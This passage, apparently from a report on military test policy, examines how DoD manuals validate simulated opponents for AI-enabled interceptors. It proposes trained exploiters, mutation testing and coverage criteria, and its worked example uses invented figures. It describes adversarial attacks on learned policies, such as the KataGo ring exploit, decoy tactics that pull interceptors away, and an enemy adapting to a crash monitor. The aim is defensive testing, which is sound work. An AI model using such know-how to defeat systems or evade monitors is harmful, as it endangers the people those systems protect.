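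Suppose analysts have watched an enemy play rock-paper-scissors and seen rock 60 percent of the time and paper 40 percent. A simulated player with the same frequencies matches the referent exactly. The system from the first worked example, which never plays rock, gains 1/3 per round against this player. A simulated player that sometimes played scissors would match the referent less well, even though it could expose the system's weakness. Validation against known behaviour can therefore count against an opponent that the test should include.

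More recordings would help only with tactics the enemy already uses. If none of 50 recorded raids included decoys, the formula for failed searches gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 6 percent on the share of raids that do, but only for raids like the recorded ones, against the defences of the time. An enemy who learns that a new interceptor chases decoys has a new reason to use them, and recordings made before the interceptor existed can't include that response.

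A validated model of an opponent can miss tactics the opponent develops later, as one of DoD's examples shows. The GBU-12 is a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, but operators worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. If foreign analysts had validated a model of American aircraft against earlier practice, the model would have matched that practice but continued to show moving vehicles as safe after the tactic changed. DoD uses the example to explain why autonomous systems will need retesting as their missions change, but it applies equally to an enemy's weapons.

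Armed forces spend years training to a doctrine and can't adopt an arbitrary tactic overnight, so a simulated opponent that matches the referent may be the best forecast of a first encounter. A programme needs both that forecast and a search for weaknesses, because success against that opponent doesn't limit how badly the system could do later.

### The AI manual excludes reinforcement learning

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires testers to define adequacy criteria for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples such as pictures of vehicles. The Department states that the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types, so it does not cover opponents trained by reinforcement learning. The Department says it will update the manual when test procedures for these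 types of AI mature.

The Swiss air-combat policies and the net-carrying drones described earlier were trained with reinforcement learning, so a similar military system would fall outside the manual for AI systems. The rules on operational testing and simulation would still apply to it. The exclusion concerns the system under test, and Manual 5000.102 contains no similar exception for simulated threats. A developer who used reinforcement learning on both sides would have to validate the simulated enemy under Manual 5000.102, but the AI manual would not cover the system itself.

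The manual requires testers to keep an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. The dataset must include examples unlike those in training, and it should grow over time. Testers could apply the same ideas to opponents by withholding a set of them from developers and adding new ones as they find them.

The second idea, measuring adequacy, fits opponents less well. The manual's first example is the diversity of the test dataset, meaning how similar it is to the training dataset. But an opponent can be very different from the others and still reveal nothing, as the player who forfeits every round showed. The second example compares the combinations of features in the test with those in the operational environment. For a raid, this might mean checking that low altitude and decoys occur together as often as they would in combat. That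 requires knowing how the enemy will combine them, which the tester doesn't know.

### Adversarial testing in the 2025 guidebook

The 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, which happens while a system is still in development. DoD notes that the guidebook is not a directive, and CSIAC likewise distinguishes manuals, which set out what testers must do, from guidebooks, which explain how to do it.

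DoD recommends adversarial testing, in which simulated enemy forces and AI probe the system for weaknesses. It advises testers to repeat the probing as they learn more about the system and to vary the type of attack. DoD lists drawbacks, including that assumptions about the adversary's behaviour may not fully represent real threats. The only resource it offers for this method is a 2018 technical paper on autonomous vehicles.

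The guidebook treats test adequacy and coverage as a separate challenge. DoD uses "coverage" to mean the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system, which includes coverage of opponents but is broader. DoD lists the enemy's possible actions, weather, terrain and background clutter among the relevant factors, and estimates that the possible combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions.

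Yet DoD doesn't include adversarial testing among the fifteen methods it lists for adequacy and coverage. A table that matches methods to challenges marks adversarial testing as useful for five others, including exploitable vulnerabilities and black-box components, and the description of the method names the same five. The omission therefore doesn't look like a slip in one list.

The omission does not rule out using adversarial testing as evidence of adequacy, but a programme that followed the table would use it to find vulnerabilities and judge adequacy by other means, mostly by sampling conditions well. Sampling is inefficient when the weakness is rare. If one enemy tactic in 10,000 beats the system, a test of 1,000 tactics chosen at random has only about a 10 percent chance of including a winning one. An exploiter can find the weakness sooner because it uses the results of earlier engagements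 to choose what to try next, though the failed chess attack shows that it may not.

Two of the fifteen methods partly fill the gap. Testers could extend automated outlier search and boundary testing to enemy tactics. In post-acceptance testing, a red team tries to exploit the system or make it fail, but only after the armed forces have accepted it for use.

DoD's warning about assumed behaviour applies most strongly to enemies whose tactics a person wrote down. Training an exploiter removes the need to assume tactics, but the tester still has to assume the enemy's equipment and goals and what the rules allow. An exploiter finds tactics that work, but these may not be the likely enemy tactics that DoD suggests adversarial testing can reveal. The cyclic attack on KataGo, for example, worked although no human player was known to have used it.

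### Where a demand for coverage would fit

The accreditation plan offers the most freedom, because the operational test agency writes its own criteria. The agency could define the intended use as finding out how badly the system can lose to an enemy with certain equipment, and require evidence about the search for that simulated opponent. The opponent's airframe and weapons would still need a referent, but its tactics wouldn't have to match recorded ones, since the purpose would no longer be to predict what the enemy will do. The agency isn't required to write the plan this way.

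Manual 5000.102 also requires validation plans to describe any condition that the tester won't vary, or any parameter missing from the model, if it could significantly influence the results. This would cover a simulated enemy that can't release decoys. But the rule only requires disclosure, so a programme could comply by reporting the gap without fixing it.

The Department of Defense requires reports to estimate both statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, and non-statistical uncertainty, which comes from unknown but constant errors and doesn't shrink. In the rock-and-paper test, playing more rounds reduces the statistical uncertainty but not the error caused by the missing scissors player. An exploiter's score would directly estimate that error, or at least its minimum size. A simulation manager could object that the manual defines uncertainty by how well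 results agree with physical phenomena, which may not include a tactic that nobody has used.

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, the parent instruction on operational testing, requires tests to include the full range of relevant threats expected during a programme's life. "Full range" supports a demand for coverage, but "relevant" and "expected" let a programme leave out tactics that intelligence analysts haven't predicted. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, is more helpful because it calls for testing that gives confidence that such weapons will function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. Under Manual 5000.101, testers must satisfy the directive where it applies. Tests against a fixed set of opponents that never respond to the system provide poor evidence of how it will perform against an adaptive enemy.

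Live fire tests of AI systems must also include counter-AI techniques, such as evasion. The Department of Defense defines evasion broadly enough to include any deliberate attempt to manipulate an AI system out of its intended function, so an exploiter that lures an interceptor away from the base arguably counts as evasion. But the other techniques, such as poisoning training data and extracting information, are closer to cyber attacks than to tactics, so a programme could meet the requirement without training any opponent.

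Some requirements can't support a demand for evidence of an opponent's diversity or exploitability. Referent-based validation covers only behaviour that somebody has already documented. When testers of AI systems accredit a mixed live and simulated setup, the manual directs them to focus on how faithfully it represents the Department's own system and the environment, and doesn't mention the enemy. Instruction 5000.61 also recommends assessing a simulation's maturity, for example by its history of use. For an opponent, a long history can be a disadvantage, since developers have had more time to train against it.

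In 2020, Porter and colleagues wanted testers to move away from fixed exploitation requirements and compare how fast an adversary can develop an exploit with how fast the developer can counter it. Neither 2024 manual sets such a measure. It would be useful but not sufficient, because repairing KataGo took far less computing than attacking it, yet a new exploiter still beat the repaired program at low search.

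### An opponent that doesn't exist until the test

Exploiters are also hard to fit into the accreditation timetable. Manual 5000.102 assumes that testers start with a simulated enemy, then validate it, accredit it and use it. But an exploiter does not exist until the developer has frozen the system and the tester has trained the exploiter against it. The validation plan must list the specific test points in advance, but an exploiter chooses its own engagements, perhaps a million of them. For programmes under special oversight, the Director's office must also receive the plan at least 30 days before the test, the required accreditation or the runs for record.

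A tester could treat the training as preparation and count only the final engagements as runs for record. The plan could then specify the number and starting conditions of those engagements, and describe the training method instead of the finished opponent. The agency would accredit the simulated aircraft, weapons and rules before training and check the exploiter against those limits afterward. The manual doesn't describe this procedure, so the tester and the agency would have to agree on it before training began.

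The Department of Defense requires that any report revealing a weakness an adversary could exploit be protected throughout the programme. A collection of successful exploiters would help other programmes test similar systems, but it would also show an enemy how to beat those systems. Few such results are therefore likely to become public, and a programme may have to train its own exploiters even when another has already found the same weakness.

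## What would an accreditation criterion for opponent coverage have to specify?

An operational test agency writes its own accreditation criteria, so it could ask for evidence of opponent coverage without waiting for a new manual. It would first have to turn the general goal of including an opponent that beats the system into requirements that a tester can meet or fail. Some of these can come from research on game-playing agents, and others from software engineering, where testers also need to know whether their tests would catch a fault.

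### Accrediting a population or judging a system

An agency could accredit a population of opponents before anyone has finished the system under test, perhaps so that several programmes can share the population. The agency would then be claiming that the population covers every system of a stated kind, such as short-range interceptors. When it later judges one system, after the developer has frozen a version, it makes a narrower claim, that this version does no worse than a stated result against the opponents that a stated search can find.

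The notation of Garnelo and colleagues connects the two. Write P for the population, A for the set of all admissible opponents and φ(v, w) for the result of system v against opponent w. The worst results are

f_P(v) = min over w in P of φ(v, w) and f_A(v) = min over w in A of φ(v, w).

Since every member of P is also in A, f_P(v) is never lower than f_A(v), so apart from sampling error, a population can overrate a system but never underrate it. Nobody can compute f_A(v) in a large game, but v's result against an exploiter trained to beat it, E(v), is at least f_A(v). The population therefore overrates v by at least f_P(v) − E(v). If this difference is large for even one sample system, the agency shouldn't accredit the population as a measure of worst results. Small differences for many sample systems are weaker evidence, because the exploiters may have failed to find the systems' weaknesses.

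| | Accrediting a population | Judging one system |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before the final version exists | After the developer freezes a version |
| Measures that help | Exploitability of the enemy-side population, share of deliberately weakened systems it exposes, coverage of starting conditions | Worst result after exploiter runs, the exploiters' training curves, computing needed to push the system below the threshold |
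| Measures that mislead | Members' ratings, number of members, effective diversity | Average score against the population |

### What the opponent may do

The tester has to declare the set A before the search starts. The declaration would cover the enemy's equipment and numbers, what it can observe, the area and duration of the engagement, how the simulator scores it, and what the enemy wants, including how much it cares about its own losses.

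The set of opponents is a design choice, and adding opponents to it can only lower the worst result or leave it unchanged. A developer who wants a good figure therefore has a reason to argue for a narrow set, and two programmes can compare their figures only if they declared the same set. The test agency should write the declaration, and the accreditation should quote it beside the result.

A search tool can also leave the declared set without anyone noticing. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) object that most earlier work on testing learned policies directly altered the agent's situation, producing situations that could never arise. They count an episode as valid only if each situation in it can be reached from the start under the environment's rules. For a military test, this means the exploiter should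 affect the interceptors only by flying, shooting, jamming and releasing decoys within its declared limits. It shouldn't be able to write false positions into their sensors unless the declared enemy has equipment that does this.

Some admissible raids cannot be stopped. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with driving and walking agents, which are not at fault when they crash in impossible situations. It counts a crash only if a separately trained, more robust reference policy succeeded from the same starting conditions. This filter can discard real faults, because the reference policy may share them. The reference policy for driving failed in 2.5 percent of random situations.

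The filter also doesn't transfer directly to an opponent that reacts. An exploiter trained against one interceptor policy may do badly against another because it never trained against that one. A better check would be to freeze the exploiter and train a new defender against it with the same interceptors. If that defender stops most raids, the weakness is in the system's policy and retraining might remove it. If it doesn't, the interceptors may be inadequate, or the defender's training may have failed. A commander needs to know about both kinds of loss, so the tester should report the unstoppable raids separately instead of deleting them.

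### How much of the space the population covers

Testers have a well-developed way to measure coverage of conditions they can list. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* starts from the finding that many software failures need two or more factors to occur together. It measures the share of all two-way, three-way and higher combinations of factors that a test set includes, and the missing combinations indicate the remaining risk.

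Suppose a raid has four features with two values each: low or high altitude, few or many aircraft, decoys or none, and jamming or none. That makes 16 possible raids. These five include every possible pair of values:

| Raid | Altitude | Aircraft | Decoys | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Few | No | No |
| 2 | Low | Many | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | High | Few | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | High | Many | No | Yes |
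| 5 | High | Many | Yes | No |

Two-way coverage is therefore 100 percent. The five raids include 20 of the 32 possible three-way combinations, or 62.5 percent. One of the missing combinations is a small, low raid with decoys. If only that combination defeats the interceptors, the test will miss the weakness, but the tester can at least list the combination as untested.

NIST, the US standards agency, is developing measures of this kind for autonomous systems because it considers conventional test coverage unusable for them. It held a kickoff workshop for the project at Virginia Tech in September 2024. The approach suits the part of the declaration that covers equipment, numbers and starting positions. It can't measure coverage of tactics, because a policy is a response to everything the other side does and can't be described by a short list of values. For example, the KataGo exploiters that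 captured rings all played on the same board and under the same rules as ordinary opponents, so a table of starting conditions would have put them all in the same cell.

A criterion could therefore set a minimum of full two-way, or perhaps three-way, coverage of the declared conditions. Evidence about tactics has to come from other methods. Defence cyber testers already combine methods in this way. *Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process* lists compliance testing, table-top exercises, red teaming and combinatorial testing as the main ones, and explains that testers use several because each has its own weaknesses.

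### Several searches, with the budget stated

For tactics, the main evidence is what exploiters can find, so the criterion has to specify how much searching they must do. Kang and colleagues compared plain random testing with five published methods that search for starting conditions in which a learned policy fails. Each ran five times on the same hardware, for 12 hours per run. The table gives average results for a car in the driving simulator CARLA. The last column groups the failures by how the car moved before it failed.

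| Method | Tests run | Failures found | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2,380 | 188 | 10.4 |
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 6.2 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures but the fewest kinds. Results also varied widely between runs. For example, the standard deviation of MDPFuzz's failure count was 55 percent of its mean. In all three test problems, different methods found failures from starting conditions that hardly overlapped. Kang and colleagues conclude that no single method covers every blind spot. Two methods that reached the same fault from different starting points would count as finding different failures, so the real overlap may be larger. Even so, a tester who relied on one method would have a poor idea of what the others could find.

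These searches vary the conditions around a policy and have no learning opponent, but their results show that stating a budget in tests or in hours can change which method looks better. In Mountain Car, a small problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill, 1.21 percent of CureFuzz's tests found a failure, compared with 0.91 percent for random testing. But random testing ran seven times as many tests in the same 12 hours and found 5,731 failures to CureFuzz's 1,045.

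Zolfagharian and colleagues measured the test budget in episodes. Their method, STARLA, recombines past episodes with a genetic algorithm and uses a trained model to predict which will contain a fault. Given the same number of episodes, it found significantly more faults than random testing in Mountain Car and in a pole-balancing problem. A budget in episodes favours methods that do a lot of computation per test, while a budget in hours favours fast ones. The criterion should state both budgets, because the main constraint is the number of engagements when a combat simulator is slow and computation when it is fast.

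The criterion should also specify how much access testers need to the system. STARLA needs the system's training data but not its network, which may suit a tester whose contractor won't release the policy. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary restrictions have turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers, and they recommend that testers obtain rights to the decision software. An agency that wants exploiters with gray-box access has to put this access in the contract years before the test.

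Exploiters should count as independent only if their developers didn't build the system or the population, and used different algorithms and starting policies, not only different random seeds. DoD recommends independent, government-owned simulations to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals, and the same reasoning applies to the people who train the opponents.

### Planting weaknesses to test the testers

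A search that finds no weakness is informative only if it would have found one that existed. Software engineers use mutation testing to check whether their tests would catch a fault. Suppose a program fires at targets closer than 40 kilometres. A tool changes "closer than" to "farther than" and reruns the tests on the altered program, called the mutant. If any test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. If all the tests still pass, they would probably have missed a real fault of that kind.

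The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018) explains that engineers have to first remove equivalent mutants, whose changes don't affect the program's behaviour. For example, if the program already rejects every target beyond 35 kilometres, changing the 40 to 41 has no effect, and no test could detect it.

For opponents, the tester can weaken copies of the system. Take the rock-paper-scissors player who mixes all three moves evenly, and make three copies, each of which never plays one move and splits its rounds between the other two. The original ties with everyone on average. The copies get these results:

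| Weakened copy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never plays rock | 0 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Never plays paper | −1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |
| Never plays scissors | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

A population of rock and paper exposes two of the three copies. The copy it fails to expose never plays rock, so the tester learns what kind of opponent is missing. Adding scissors raises the score from two thirds to one, while adding a thousand more rock players doesn't change it. The single opponent who mixes evenly exposes none of the copies, even though it had perfect population exploitability.

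Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *muPRL*, developed mutation testing for policies trained by reinforcement learning. They collected faults that developers had reported online and turned them into ways of spoiling a training run, such as cutting it short or changing how much the agent values later rewards. They trained ten normal agents and ten agents for each spoiled version, using the same random seeds in each pair. A test killed a mutant if the mutant failed significantly more often than its normal twin. They discarded mutants that they couldn't distinguish from the original even in the mutants' own training situations, and those that failed in more than 90 percent of the situations the original handled.

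They then compared two sets of tests. The weak set contained 50 starting situations that the normal agent found easy. The strong set contained 100 that were predicted to be hard by a separate network trained on each mutant's failures. Each cell gives the mutation scores for two learning algorithms.

| Task | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 0.66, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.55 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 0.08, 0.31 | 0.73, 0.77 |
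| Parking a car | 0.20, 0.03 | 0.95, 0.53 |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | 0.00, 0.05 | 0.17, 0.10 |

Except in pole balancing, the scores clearly separated the better tests from the worse ones, although the strong set's larger size may account for part of the difference. The last row is the most useful to a military tester because it shows that even the strong tests caught at most 17 percent of the weakened robots, which nobody could have learned from the normal robot's performance.

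The choice of planted weaknesses matters because ones that are too obvious would make any population of opponents look adequate. When Thomas and colleagues ran the same comparison on mutants from an earlier tool, the weak tests killed 83 to 100 percent of them, as many as the strong tests or more. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), which introduced that tool, found that running the agents in modified environments caught mutants that the original environment missed, and that the definition of a kill affected the results.

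### How a calibration step could work

Nobody appears to have published a calibration of learned opponents against planted weaknesses, so the following procedure is a proposal. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) is a precedent from software. Its title describes the same idea of grading a search tool by the artificial faults it can find.

1. One team makes weakened copies of a reference system, each with a single weakness. For every copy it also writes a "key", an admissible opponent that exploits the weakness.
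2. The team runs each key against both the copy and the original. It discards copies that the key doesn't beat much more often than it beats the original, and copies that lose to almost everyone.
3. A second team, which hasn't seen the keys, runs the population against the remaining copies. The population exposes a copy if some member pushes it well below the original's worst result.
4. The second team gives each exploiter the same copies, and counts how many weaknesses it finds within the budget it will have in the real test.

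The copies can come from three sources. The team can deliberately flaw the training, as Thomas and colleagues did, for instance by always starting the interceptors from the same positions. This produces weaknesses that nobody designed, but some will have no known exploit, so the team may have to train one. The team can also build in a weakness by hand, such as an interceptor that ignores anything below 100 metres. The best source may be an old version of the system that somebody has already beaten. For example, someone testing a method that searches for Go exploits could run it on the 2022 KataGo. If it can't find the ring attack there, its failure to find exploits in other systems is weak evidence that they have none.

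Evidence from ordinary software suggests how far to trust such a score. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites research on 357 real faults in five applications. Of the faults, 73 percent were coupled to common kinds of mutant, meaning roughly that tests that caught the mutant also caught the fault, but 17 percent were coupled to no mutant. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) examined almost 15 million mutants. It found that developers who used mutants wrote more tests, and that mutation testing would have flagged gaps in testing that let past high-priority faults through.

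*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites research that found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults once the number of tests was held constant. A larger population will expose more copies just by having more members, so a tester should compare populations of equal size. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* reports that the ability to find real faults improves significantly only at high scores, which supports requiring a high score. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), hand-planted faults can make a test suite look worse at finding real faults than it is, so a low score on hand-planted weaknesses is a reason to investigate before rejecting the exploiters.

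### The threshold and the expiry date

The threshold should come from the mission, such as the share of raids an airfield can tolerate letting through, and the agency should fix it before the search starts. The tester doesn't know the game value, but a minimum acceptable result doesn't depend on it. The agency could also require that no exploiter push the system below the minimum within a stated budget, and it could run the same search against the system's predecessor for comparison.

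The criterion also has to define what counts as failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish reward faults, where an agent scores poorly, from functional faults, where it does something unsafe, possibly while scoring well. An interceptor that stops every raid by flying through a civilian air corridor has a functional fault. An exploiter rewarded only for getting through isn't trained to find that fault, so the programme needs at least one exploiter rewarded for provoking unsafe behaviour.

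Retraining a system should invalidate any earlier judgement of it, even if the retraining was meant to remove a weakness. Porter and colleagues warn that changing a network enough to stop an attack can degrade its main function. They recommend testing whether attacks trained against old versions still work on later ones, but, as with KataGo, a system that passes this test still needs a new search for attacks.

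A population can stay accredited when a system is retrained, since the agency accredited it for a whole class of systems. It should lose its accreditation if the developer has trained against it, if the simulator changes, or if an exploiter finds a large gap that no member of the population revealed. New intelligence about the enemy's equipment changes the declared set of opponents and so ends both accreditations. Lanus and Freeman (2025) also describe using combinatorial testing to recognise when an AI system is leaving the conditions it can handle. In the field, a combination of conditions that no test included could prompt a new test.

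### A worked example with invented figures

Every figure in this example is invented. Six interceptor drones, all flown by one learned policy, defend an airfield against raids of up to eight uncrewed aircraft. The agency has declared the attackers' speeds, sensors and decoys, and it requires the system to stop at least 60 percent of the raids by each admissible opponent the test finds.

The test population has 24 members, six of them scripts and 18 from three separate training teams. The testers then run 15 searches, five with each of three methods, and allow 2 million engagements per search. They replay each chosen opponent in 1,000 new engagements so that a lucky run doesn't decide the result.

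| Opponent | Raids stopped (invented) |
|---|---|
| Average over the 24 members | 91% |
| Worst of the 24 members | 78% |
| Worst exploiter trained from scratch, black-box access | 71% |
| Worst exploiter started from a population member, black-box access | 64% |
| Worst exploiter that could query the policy | 43% |
| The same exploiter without queries in the final engagements | 52% |

With 1,000 engagements, the invented 43 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 40 to 46 percent. The winning exploiter sends its decoys in low, waits until all six interceptors have chased them, and attacks from the other side. A new defender trained against a frozen copy of this exploiter stops 85 percent of its raids, so the interceptors are good enough and the weakness is in the policy. A replay with a more detailed sensor model gives 45 percent, so the simpler sensor model doesn't explain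 the result.

For the calibration, another team plants weaknesses in 20 copies of an earlier policy. The population exposes 11 of them, and the exploiters, with one search per method on each copy, find 18. If the planted weaknesses were a random sample of possible ones, this result would put the search's detection rate above 72 percent with 95 percent confidence. They aren't, so that figure applies only to weaknesses like the planted ones.

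The invented numbers would justify this statement about the population:

The 24 opponents are acceptable for comparing versions of the interceptor policy and for checking whether known weaknesses have returned, but not for estimating a system's worst result. They exposed 11 of 20 planted weaknesses, and the current system's worst result against them was too high by about 35 percentage points or more.

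They would justify a different statement about the system:

> Version 4 stopped 43 percent of raids by the most damaging admissible opponent found in 15 searches of 2 million engagements each. That opponent could query the policy during training and combat. Without queries in combat, the figure was 52 percent. Both figures are below the required 60 percent. A more damaging opponent may exist. This finding applies only to version 4, the declared enemy equipment and the current simulator.

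If the testers had used only the fixed population, they could truthfully have reported that the system stopped at least 78 percent of raids by every opponent it faced. A reader would naturally have taken that as a comfortable pass.

Suppose the developer then repairs the policy, and 15 new searches all fail to push the share of raids it stops below 60 percent. By the earlier formula, such a search probably has less than an 18 percent chance of succeeding, or less than 45 percent for any one method, since each method had only five attempts. The agency could accept the system on that evidence and the 18 planted weaknesses that the search found, but it could not state that the system stops at least 60 percent of raids by every possible enemy.

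### What is already in use

Published results support using exploiters, several search methods, mutation testing for learned policies, and combinatorial coverage for conditions that testers can list. Applying mutation testing to populations of opponents and training a new defender to check an exploit are proposals, as are the rules for ending an accreditation. No experiment has settled the size of the budget or the threshold, so both are matters of judgement.

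None of the Department of Defense texts described earlier adopts such a criterion. DoD's guidance on adversarial testing comes closest, but it sets no search budget, calibration step or pass mark. Porter and colleagues' proposal to measure an adversary's effort is advice from a research institute, not department policy. NIST's work concerns input conditions more than opponents. Other countries' test agencies or classified programmes may have gone further.

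### Objections

The criterion would not have to fail every system, even if every system is exploitable in a large game, because it does not require a system to be unbeatable. The invented interceptor would fail at 43 percent but might pass at 65 percent. Porter and colleagues consider a similar problem with attacks that feed misleading inputs to a network. If testers assume that the enemy has a copy of the network and unlimited computing, they will always conclude that a fully autonomous weapon is unsafe to field. Porter and colleagues instead recommend measuring the attacker's effort, as they do for tactics, and how long an attack stays useful. If every system did fail at a modest search budget, the agency would need to know it, and would have a reason to restrict what such systems may do unsupervised.

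The agency should report the results against validated, realistic opponents beside the exploiters' results, and say what access each exploiter needed. An exploiter that needed 2 million engagements against a frozen copy of the policy isn't a forecast of next month's raid, so a commander deciding whether to send the interceptors on one patrol might rely mostly on the results against realistic opponents. The worst result matters more to someone buying thousands of copies of the same policy, because an enemy who finds one weakness can use it against all of them.

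Developers will train against any test set they can see, and the score will rise without the system improving elsewhere. Testers can withhold opponents and planted weaknesses, as the AI manual requires for test data, but a developer who sees enough scores can guess what is in the set. Newly trained exploiters protect better, because no developer can train against them in advance. The agency can then give developers the old ones. Kang and colleagues found that retraining agents on discovered crashes usually made them more robust, with the largest gains from the methods that had looked for variety.

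Most of the computation goes into calibration. In the invented example, the 15 searches need 30 million engagements, or about three and a half days on 100 simulators that each run one engagement per second. Testing three searches on each of 20 weakened copies needs another 120 million engagements, or two weeks. Using all 15 searches on every copy would take more than two months. The agency could reduce the computation by first running the population that needs little compute and stopping if the system fails. It could also reuse the calibration for later versions while the exploiters and simulator stay the same. None of this is practical with a simulator that takes ten minutes per engagement. The tester would have to search in a faster, cruder model, replay only the best opponents in the slow one, and should then claim correspondingly less.

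A file of working exploits is also a guide to defeating the system. Kellin Pelrine learned to beat top Go programs by studying an exploiter's game records, so the agency would have to protect recordings of the opponent's wins as well as the opponent itself. It can publish the statement and the score inside the programme and keep the opponents, the recordings and the planted keys with a small team. But Porter and colleagues expect an adversary to obtain a copy of the system eventually and train its own attack. Not searching for exploits would leave the enemy's chances unchanged and stop the developer from repairing the weakness first. The exploits can also help defend the system. Kang and colleagues trained monitors on discovered crashes, and the monitors usually recognised dangerous situations with over 95 percent accuracy, even when another search method had found the crashes. An enemy who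 adapts to the monitor would be harder to catch, so the agency would have to include the monitor in the frozen system and attack both together.
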